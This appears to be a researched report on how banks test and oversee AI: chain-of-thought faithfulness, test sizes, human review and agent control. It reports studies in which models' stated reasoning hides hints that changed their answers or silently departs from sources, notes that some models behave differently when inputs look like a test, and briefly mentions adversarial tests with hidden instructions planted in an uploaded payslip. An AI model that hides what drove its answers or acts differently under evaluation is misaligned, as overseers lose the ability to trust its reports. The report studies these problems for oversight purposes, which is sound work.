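The bank also hasn't seen the supplier's training data, so its validators can't hold some of it back for testing or check whether it resembles the bank's own customer data. They can't rule out that published test questions were in the training data. If the questions were, a high score would partly measure memorization.

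### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Unlike credit models, language models can produce reasons in plain English. Many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A bank might want to record this text as the explanation of a decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its conclusion. The reasoning steps must influence the conclusion, and the text must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. Researchers call an explanation that meets this standard "faithful". An unfaithful explanation can be just as persuasive, so people may trust the model for the wrong reasons.

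To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Chen and colleagues in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

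Young repeated the exercise on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit, so neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

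The type of hint mattered too. The reasoning acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. In a bank, the closest equivalent to the professor's opinion is a note in the loan file saying that the branch manager thinks highly of the applicant. A validator should worry more about that note than about something like a stolen answer key, because the reasoning is less likely to acknowledge it.

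Staff may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that wants to use stated reasoning as evidence therefore needs the full reasoning text and should keep it.

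Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence, so a keyword search can make reasoning look either less or more faithful than it is. Its experiments used small models, with about three to eight billion parameters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, which is encouraging for long calculations. But it also cites 2026 work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

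More recent work has found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a case in which a model's knowledge of a real person overrode the user's explicit request, with no sign of this in the visible reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models whose task was to stick to a source text. On what the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without any sign of it in the reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. If a bank used such a model to summarise complaints, the summary could omit a customer's implausible but true allegation, and a reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would consider that reasoning responsible.

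A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across data sets and models, although less faithful answers tended to be generated with more uncertainty. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), on medical uses, concludes that a checklist can verify what an explanation states but not whether the explanation caused the answer, which can only be tested by intervening.

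A bank can do this with fairly little effort. The validator deletes the branch manager's note, runs the case again several times and checks whether the recommendation changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) goes further by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning, to find out whether a hint causes one bad step or a slight bias that builds up. Another method tests whether the reasoning helps to predict what the model will do next. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has other models try to predict the answer for a similar real case, with and without seeing the reasoning. Its seven data sets include one on bank marketing and one on income. If the reasoning for one applicant doesn't help predict the result for a very similar applicant, it explains little about how the model decides.

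A model's stated reasoning is useful for finding errors, such as a wrong figure or an unlawful consideration. The bank learns much less from reasoning that looks fine, and shouldn't copy it into a refusal letter as the reason for the decision.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a language model's internal calculations instead of its words. For example, researchers can train a "probe", a small statistical model that uses the internal values to estimate whether an answer is right. Young cites work suggesting that these values may contain information about correctness that the language model's stated reasoning leaves out.

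A validator could use a probe as an additional alarm. The bank could measure how many known errors it catches and how many good answers it flags, as with any fraud model. But a probe tests for one fault that someone anticipated, so it can't rule out others.

Broader claims for these tools have not held up well in practice. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the input, and found that explanations made with interpretability tools were no better than ones based on the transcript alone, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning test used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and better tools may do better. Still, a validator with a limited budget would get more from reading transcripts and changing inputs. Most of these tools also need access to the model's internals, which a bank has if it runs an open-weight model itself but usually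 lacks if it rents a closed one.

### Building a test

If the bank can't derive the assistant's behaviour from its workings, it has to measure that behaviour. It should start by writing down what counts as a failure, since "wrong answer" is too vague. The assistant might misstate a fee, reveal another customer's data, promise a payment holiday that the bank won't grant, or fail to pass a borrower in distress to staff. These failures need different limits. The bank might tolerate a clumsy explanation in one conversation in 100, but not a data leak in one in 1,000.

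The test questions should come from real work. The bank could draw conversations at random from last year's exchanges between borrowers and staff, remove the personal details, and have experienced staff list what a good reply must and must not contain. For example, a reply about early repayment must state the correct fee and must not promise to waive it. Unlike a single sample answer, a list like this allows for different wordings.

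Staff will make mistakes in these lists. MMLU, one of the exams Young used, is among the most common tests of language models, yet about 6.7% of its official answers are wrong. At that rate, a set of 3,000 questions would contain about 200 errors. Someone should therefore recheck every apparent failure and a sample of apparent successes.

People then grade the replies. At least two people should independently grade some of the same replies, because if they can't agree on what a failure is, the definition needs work. To grade larger numbers of replies, the bank can use a second language model, but it must first compare that model's grades with those given by people.

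The bank also needs adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to make the assistant fail. A tester might pretend to be a borrower's spouse, or upload a payslip containing hidden instructions to the model. These tests find faults that ordinary questions would almost never reveal. But they can't show how often the assistant will fail in normal use, because the testers chose the questions for their difficulty. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, it doesn't follow that 30% of conversations will go wrong. If none succeed, the testers may have missed attacks that would work.

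### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So the bank can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. There could still be about 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

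In general, if *n* tests produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table also shows how long staff would take to grade the tests at five minutes each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures in a million conversations at that rate | Clean tests needed | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 25 hours |
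| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The testing in the last row would take one person about 15 years, so a bank might understandably stop at 3,000 tests. But finding no faults in 3,000 tests is weak evidence that rarer faults are absent. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the bank would still find none 74% of the time.

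One failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. If the bank then fixes the fault and runs the same questions again, a clean result shows little more than that the fix worked on those questions. The bank needs new questions, and it also needs new tests if the supplier changes the model.

The arithmetic assumes that tests are independent, and banks can easily break that assumption. Suppose staff write 300 questions and a language model rewrites each in ten ways. If all ten versions of a question pass or fail together, the bank has only 300 independent tests, and a run with no failures supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. The correct limit is usually between the two, so banks should not count each rewording as an independent test.

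Not every assistant must meet the strictest row. If staff misstate a fee in one conversation in 200, an assistant that does so in fewer than one in 1,000 is an improvement, and 3,000 tests without an error would be enough to show it. But this comparison makes the assistant look slightly better than it is, because staff errors tend to differ from person to person, whereas a model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question.

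For some failures, the bank can also avoid sampling. Ordinary software can compare every fee the assistant quotes with the loan record and block the message if they differ. This catches wrong amounts and dates, but not a poor tone or a missed hint that the borrower is in trouble.

### Faulty graders and the wrong questions

Even a large enough test can give the wrong answer, because results can depend heavily on the grader, as Young's study shows. When a language model graded 10,276 cases, the average rate at which reasoning acknowledged the hints was 69.7%. The rate was 82.6% for the same cases when another automated grader looked for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the results were 68.3% and 98.9%, which moved it from seventh place among the 12 models to first. The language model had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint,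 while a keyword match counted any mention. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from different definitions of what counts as acknowledging a hint, which a bank might have thought it had already settled.

Graders can also make mistakes, which matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose a bank runs 300,000 tests with a model grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies. Staff would have about 3,000 false alarms to check, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the tests would contain only about three real failures, and a grader that misses a fifth of failures might well miss one of them. To measure how often the grader misses failures, the bank needs to test it on known ones. Even a grader that caught every failure in a set of 50 could be missing up to about 6% of failures in general.

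The result also depends on which questions are tested. If a twentieth of the borrowers have poor English, a random set of 3,000 questions includes about 150 from them. If the assistant makes no errors on those 150, that supports an upper limit of only 2% on its failure rate for the group. The assistant could fail these borrowers 20 times as often as the overall limit suggests, and the overall result would look just as good. The bank can address this by testing more questions from the groups that matter and reporting each group separately. Last year's conversations may also be a poor guide to next year's, because borrowers ask a machine different things from what they ask a person, and a rise in interest rates could change the questions in a week. Some models also behave differently when an input looks like a test, so good results may not carry over fully to real use.

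### Trials and monitoring

A trial alongside staff deals with some of these problems. For a few weeks, the assistant drafts a reply to each real message while staff answer as usual, without seeing the draft, and graders later compare the two. The messages are current and weren't written for a test. The bank also gets a failure rate for its staff, which it may never have measured. Customers never see the drafts, so the drafts can't harm them, but the trial also can't show how borrowers would respond to the assistant. To learn that, the bank has to release it to a small share of customers and expand gradually.

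After launch, the bank can grade a random sample of conversations each week. Suppose it grades 1,000 and expects one failure among them. If it sets an alarm at four failures, chance alone will trigger it about once a year. If the true failure rate triples, the alarm will have only about a one in three chance of going off each week, so it will take about three weeks on average. With about 19,000 conversations a week, about 170 borrowers would probably have received a bad answer by then. A larger sample would reveal the change sooner but cost more to grade.

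A bank can't afford a random sample large enough to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It has to look where such failures are likely to be, such as in complaints, conversations that borrowers abandon, and cases where staff reversed what the assistant had told the customer. This search is less rigorous than random sampling, which the bank still needs because a fall in complaints might mean only that borrowers haven't noticed the errors.

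### What UK firms have learned by testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme is for firms ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, and began working with the first in October 2025. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* lists NatWest, Monzo, Santander and four others in that group. Many of their systems were for retail customers, such as those for helping people resolve debts or providing financial advice. FCA staff and a technical partner, Advai, help the firms with evaluation methods, governance and monitoring systems in use. Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS are in the second group, which started testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).

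QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that the FCA's evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the programme shows that large banks are willing to test in front of a regulator, but not how often their systems fail. The evaluation will cover only a small group of volunteers with unusual support. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that firms also told the FCA beforehand that they were worried about data quality and the transparency of suppliers' models. Expert help with testing can only partly make up for these problems.

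On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists three subjects: duties to consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning how well a firm copes with disruption. The examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), but they cover how firms test results across customer groups. This could add to a bank's workload, because supporting a failure rate limit of one in 1,000 for each of ten groups would take 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

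The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026), and it holds firms responsible for the AI services they buy. Yet most firms in the 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. A supplier may have run far more tests than any bank could run, but not on the bank's own fees, loan terms or customers.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to become stricter and warn that it has detected failings at more than 200 financial firms. This count of firms doesn't show how serious the failings were or how often customers received wrong answers.

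Firms may learn more about rare failures if they share information about them. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about once a year at the bank in this example, where staff might dismiss it as a fluke. Across 20 banks with similar assistants, it would happen about 20 times a year, often enough for someone to notice the pattern.

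## Does human review keep AI decisions under control?

When testing can't rule out rare failures, a bank can still have a person check the AI's output. European law relies on the same idea. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

A human in the loop approves each output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a third role, a human "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. For the €10,000 loans, an officer who signs off each refusal is in the loop, an officer who watches automatic refusals come through and can pause them is on the loop, and a manager who reads the monthly default figures and adjusts the cut-off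 is over the loop.

### What a reviewer needs

An officer can sign a refusal without reviewing it. To review it properly, she needs time to read the file, enough skill to recognise a bad refusal, and information beyond the model's score, such as bank statements or a call with the applicant. With just the score, she can only agree or guess. If she finds a mistake, she needs the authority to reverse the decision without asking the team that built the model.

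Loan officers must also be able to disagree with the model without being penalized. If the bank blames them for every override that ends in default, but blames nobody when a loan the model approved defaults, they are safer always agreeing with the model.

A bank can check some of this in its own logs. Officers who close most files within ten seconds aren't reading them. A low reversal rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that officers accept every decision without checking or that the model is rarely wrong. The bank can find out which by slipping in files with known errors and counting how many the officers catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, the bank knows their catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

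### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. The classic evidence comes from outside banking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 aviation study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

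Part of the problem is that errors are rare. An officer who spends three minutes on each decision gets through 140 in a seven-hour day. If 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong, she sees one or two errors a day. If 0.1% are wrong, she sees about one every seven working days. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers may also make less effort when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters were more likely to free-ride on an algorithm's advice when its quality was very high. So a bank can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors as its AI improves.

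The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to overrule good advice because it comes from a machine. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers discounted an AI's advice and may have done worse than the AI would have done alone. One explanation is that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's.

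It is difficult to train officers to overrule the AI's wrong decisions without also overruling its good ones. Warning them to be sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it could also lead them to overrule more good decisions.

### Experiments on lending decisions

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers stop a biased AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. In the banking version, a game stood in for the loan. Borrowers received experimental money worth €4.30, tripled it and decided how much to return. The professionals' pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers gave back.

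About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. Those who decided alone had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among those advised by the fair AI, while those advised by the biased AI discriminated against women. Yet neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. An online game with small stakes can't establish how often this happens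 in a bank, but the result is evidence against relying on human review to prevent discrimination, especially since the researchers had warned the professionals about the bias.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether lending staff make good use of an accurate model. In the study, 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,450 decisions to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

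| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | about 68% |
| Application and the AI's estimated chance of repayment | about 70% |
| Application and whether that estimate was above 50% | about 74% |
| AI's decision with no specialist | 82% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time. Seeing the AI's full score raised the specialists' accuracy by two points, which wasn't statistically significant, while seeing a plain yes or no raised it by six. But a yes or no based on a 30% or 70% threshold helped little or not at all. In every version, the specialists did worse than if they had simply followed the AI.

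The test put people at a disadvantage because the AI had all the information they had and more. A back-office reviewer who sees only some of the model's inputs is in the same position. People do better when they have information the model lacks.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Each firm used a machine-learning model that recommended how much credit to give each customer. A randomly chosen half could adjust the recommendation with a slider. Over the following two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the other half. The gain came from customers that were private companies with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model presumably had the least information. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider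 had worse payment results, although their total orders also grew more. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Two months is short, and suppliers have reasons to extend credit that banks don't.

The evidence from a Chinese small-business lender is less encouraging. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit on the terms the AI recommended. The loan officers' changes raised profit in 52% of cases but lowered it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. The comparison leaves out applications that officers turned down, so it doesn't count any losses they prevented by refusing bad loans.

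The officers had usually spent about 30 minutes talking to the applicant. They added more value when their notes recorded details such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, late on Fridays (when weekly targets were due) and in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. After that, the officers made better use of what they learned about borrowers, and personal connections harmed their decisions less, but complex cases and fatigue harmed them more. These results support the conditions above, since time and information improved review, while sales targets worked against it even though the officers had full authority.

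Two other studies of lending suggest that reviewers can have information that the model lacks. *Second Opinions* used data from the US lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers set higher interest rates than the model did for borrowers with identical recorded profiles, and their increases predicted defaults that the model had missed. However, some borrowers may have paid higher rates only because reviewers were cautious.

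*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Reviewers who could see the algorithm's main reasons didn't disagree much more often, but they picked better cases to disagree on, typically ones where those reasons seemed to contradict each other. The lender refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. So even a credit model's imperfect explanations can help a reviewer decide which applications to question.

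### Results from hospitals, hiring and AI reviewers

Experiments in other fields help explain the mixed results in lending, though they can't show what a bank's own staff would catch. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and didn't allow for the overlap between those predictions and what they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a person working alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

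In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés, and a language model's biased recommendations altered their decisions. The finding fits the Joint Research Centre's result, and the study is closer to what banks now do with generative AI.

Some firms may hope to replace human reviewers with a second AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed another model's work for planted errors. In one experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. The study was small, with 540 sessions and one AI reviewer, and people may behave differently. Still, it suggests that a bank should record whether reviewers opened the bank statement as well as whether they clicked "approve".

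### The arithmetic of checking everything

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about loans, card limits and held payments. Reviewing each one for three minutes takes 500 hours, or about 71 people working seven hours each. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 100 errors, and reviewers who catch 60% of them miss 40. If the reviewers also overturn 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 198 errors. The bank ends the day with 238 wrong decisions, instead of the 100 it would have had without review.

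The table compares this with two cheaper approaches. In the last column, the AI flags its 1,000 least certain decisions, which contain 70 of the 100 errors.

| | No review | Every decision | Random 500 | Least certain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 0 | 500 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewers | 0 | 71 | 4 | 7 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 60 | 3 | 42 |
| Errors that pass | 100 | 40 | 97 | 58 |
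| Good decisions reversed | 0 | 198 | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 100 | 238 | 107 | 77 |

The value of review depends on how much mistakes cost as well as how many there are. Full review corrects 60 errors and creates 198, so, leaving aside wages, it pays only if an average error costs more than 3.3 times as much as an average wrongful reversal. On the loan terms used earlier, the bank loses €6,000 by lending to someone who defaults and €600 by turning away someone who would have repaid. If these are the two outcomes that count as errors, reviewing approvals pays, because each error corrected costs ten times as much as a wrongful reversal. Reviewing refusals doesn't pay, because there the wrongful reversals are the €6,000 mistakes.

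But this calculation covers only the bank's own losses. Applicants the bank refused have the strongest claim to a human review, so placing reviewers only where they save the bank money would not serve those applicants well.

The random sample corrects almost none of the AI's errors, but it shows the bank how often the AI is wrong. If an experienced colleague checks every reversal, the bank will confirm about 15 errors in a five-day week. If the AI's error rate doubled, the bank would confirm about 30, far more than chance would explain. A random sample can also show when review is no longer worth its cost. *Counting the Bandages* recommends judging this by the same rule of three that applies to tests of a chat assistant.

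Reviewing only uncertain cases does best in the table and needs a tenth of the staff of full review. However, it depends on the AI being uncertain about the decisions it gets wrong. Reviewers never see the 30 errors it made confidently, so the bank should also review a random sample of confident decisions. The uncertain cases are probably harder for people too. If reviewers overturn 5% of the correct decisions in this group instead of 2%, they reverse about 47 of them, and the bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions, slightly more than with no review.

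In lending, human reviewers may be weakest on the cases they are most likely to be sent. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which a bank would be most likely to send to staff. The underwriters were competing with the algorithm rather than checking its work, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would review its decisions. But it gives banks good reason to measure their reviewers' performance on hard cases before relying on them.

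Requiring a second officer to agree before a decision is reversed would reduce errors for little extra work. Under full review, officers want to reverse 258 decisions a day, and checking them all would take a second officer about 13 hours. If the second officer is equally skilled and judges independently, 36 of the 60 correct reversals and about four of the 198 wrongful ones would go through, leaving the bank with 68 wrong decisions instead of 238. Real officers share training and see the same misleading files, so the improvement would be smaller. Even so, adding two people could help more than the first 71 officers, whose reviews alone make the results worse.

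### The dispute over the human in the loop

Financial firms already had doubts about reviewing everything. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that existing controls were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials made a similar point publicly in May. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, thought human checks on individual outputs were an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process,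 they said, as they would have done before they used AI.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), saying that relying on a person to approve all the actions of agents in payments and markets was "unlikely to be realistic". In the passage that Burges Salmon quotes, she said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary. Reuters called this a potential shift in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026), after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

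*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, argues that banks and employers need an integrated oversight system with clear rules on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of results, and feedback to the people making decisions.

Other officials still want people to have a central role. An official at the European Banking Authority wants human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how the bank uses AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (May 2026). The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a banker can explain a decision without having approved it beforehand.

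The officials who question human review are right that banks make too many routine decisions for people to check each one. But making a manager accountable for the whole process doesn't catch any errors by itself. To find out how often the AI is wrong, the manager still needs people to check individual cases, though far fewer than if they reviewed every decision. The manager's accountability also does little for an applicant the bank wrongly refused, unless someone with the power to change the decision reads the file.

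### Decisions that deserve a person

Individual review makes most sense when the model lacks important information, when a mistake is hard to undo and when there are few enough cases to examine properly. The Berlin research institute HIIG gives the example of a consumer credit applicant whom the algorithm would refuse. An analyst might see that the applicant's income has changed because of parental benefits, or that they own property that could serve as collateral.

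Finding such facts takes time. Officers at the Chinese lender spent 30 minutes on each decision. At that rate, the bank would need about 714 officers to review the 10,000 decisions, or about seven to review 100 large business loans a day. A bank can't expect three-minute reviews to bring the benefits that researchers found when officers had spoken to the borrower.

Appeals are another good use of reviewers, because a customer who complains often says what went wrong. Suppose customers contest 200 decisions in a day and a fifth of these are wrong. With the same catch and overturn rates as before, reviewers would correct 24 of the 40 errors and reverse about three correct decisions. But some people with a good case never complain, perhaps because they don't know the bank made a mistake, so the bank should also review some refusals that nobody contested.

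Having a person involved can also change how customers behave. Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, where bankers had the final say over an AI's advice on investing in personal loans. The bankers changed the advice without lowering its average quality. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely than the AI's own advice, especially on riskier investments. This seemed to come from emotional trust in the banker. Yang and colleagues found no sign that it came from a belief that the advice was better.

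The customers in that experiment ended up better off because the advice was good. The same trust would have made bad advice more harmful. A bank that adds a banker who approves whatever the AI suggests may therefore leave its customers less protected than if it had told them the advice came from a machine.

### When managers answer for systems they can't influence

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. Regulators can act against an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This gives overall accountability some force, because the executive has a personal reason to ask how often the AI is wrong.

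Banks risk giving someone responsibility without the means to carry it out. In International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026), three partners at the accounting firm Grant Thornton UK write that boards are increasingly accountable for systems they may never fully understand and, in many cases, cannot control. They add that managers' duties become harder to fulfil when an outside company provides part of the technology. They think firms are still accountable for what they outsource, and that directors need to know how much autonomy a system has and what would make a person intervene.

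*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour should respond to people's reasons, and it should be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. An executive who merely signed a form does not meet the second condition. If regulators punish that executive after a failure, others may learn to demand more paperwork or block useful systems, without gaining any more control.

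It is fair to hold the executive accountable only if they have regular figures on errors and reversals, a budget for reviewers, and the power to refuse a launch or restrict a system's use. Although they can't rewrite a supplier's model, they can choose which decisions the bank lets it make. If the bank denies them these powers, they should be able to record their objection and take it to the board, and a regulator should then look first at whoever overruled them.

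The bank should be equally careful about blaming reviewers. In the example with 71 reviewers, 40 errors get through each day, so the average reviewer misses nearly three in a five-day week even when everyone performs as expected. If the bank disciplines people for each miss, they will probably start overturning more decisions to protect themselves. For each percentage point their overturn rate rises, they would reverse another 99 good decisions a day.

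## How can a bank limit and stop AI agents that act for it?

A bank officer can usually review a loan decision before any money leaves the bank. But an AI agent may take 20 actions on a single task, some seconds apart, so nobody has time to approve them all. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent can do, and it needs a way to stop the agent and repair any damage.

### What agents do in banks now

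At the end of 2025, much of banks' work with agents was still in trials. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest was testing agents that investigate complaints and Lloyds had announced a pilot for employees, while JPMorgan already used agents for back-office work. By July 2026, major US banks were using agents for regular work in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). That same month, PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) reported that about half of banks had pilots. A pilot may involve only a dozen employees, so the figure doesn't show how much of a bank's work agents do.

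Some uses are past the trial stage. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how often Claude acts on an email rather than just reading it. Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, but that use could range from a coding tool to an agent with access to payments.

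EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset* describes the bank's current AI as mostly helping employees get more done, with agents that work for hours across several applications planned for the next phase. Banks disagree about who may use coding tools, many of which are agents that write and run software. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has restricted these tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY lets everyone build with them. Goldman's rule makes it less likely that someone in marketing will create an agent that the bank never records in its inventory.

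Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a joint paper on agents that four UK regulators, including the FCA, published in March 2026. According to Financial Institutions News, the regulators found that most agents still needed close supervision and handled only a few steps. That fits the UK survey, in which 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. But by November the FCA thought firms were moving from experiments to deployment.

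### Why actions are harder to control than advice

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one task in five contains a mistake. To complete 99% of tasks without a mistake, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

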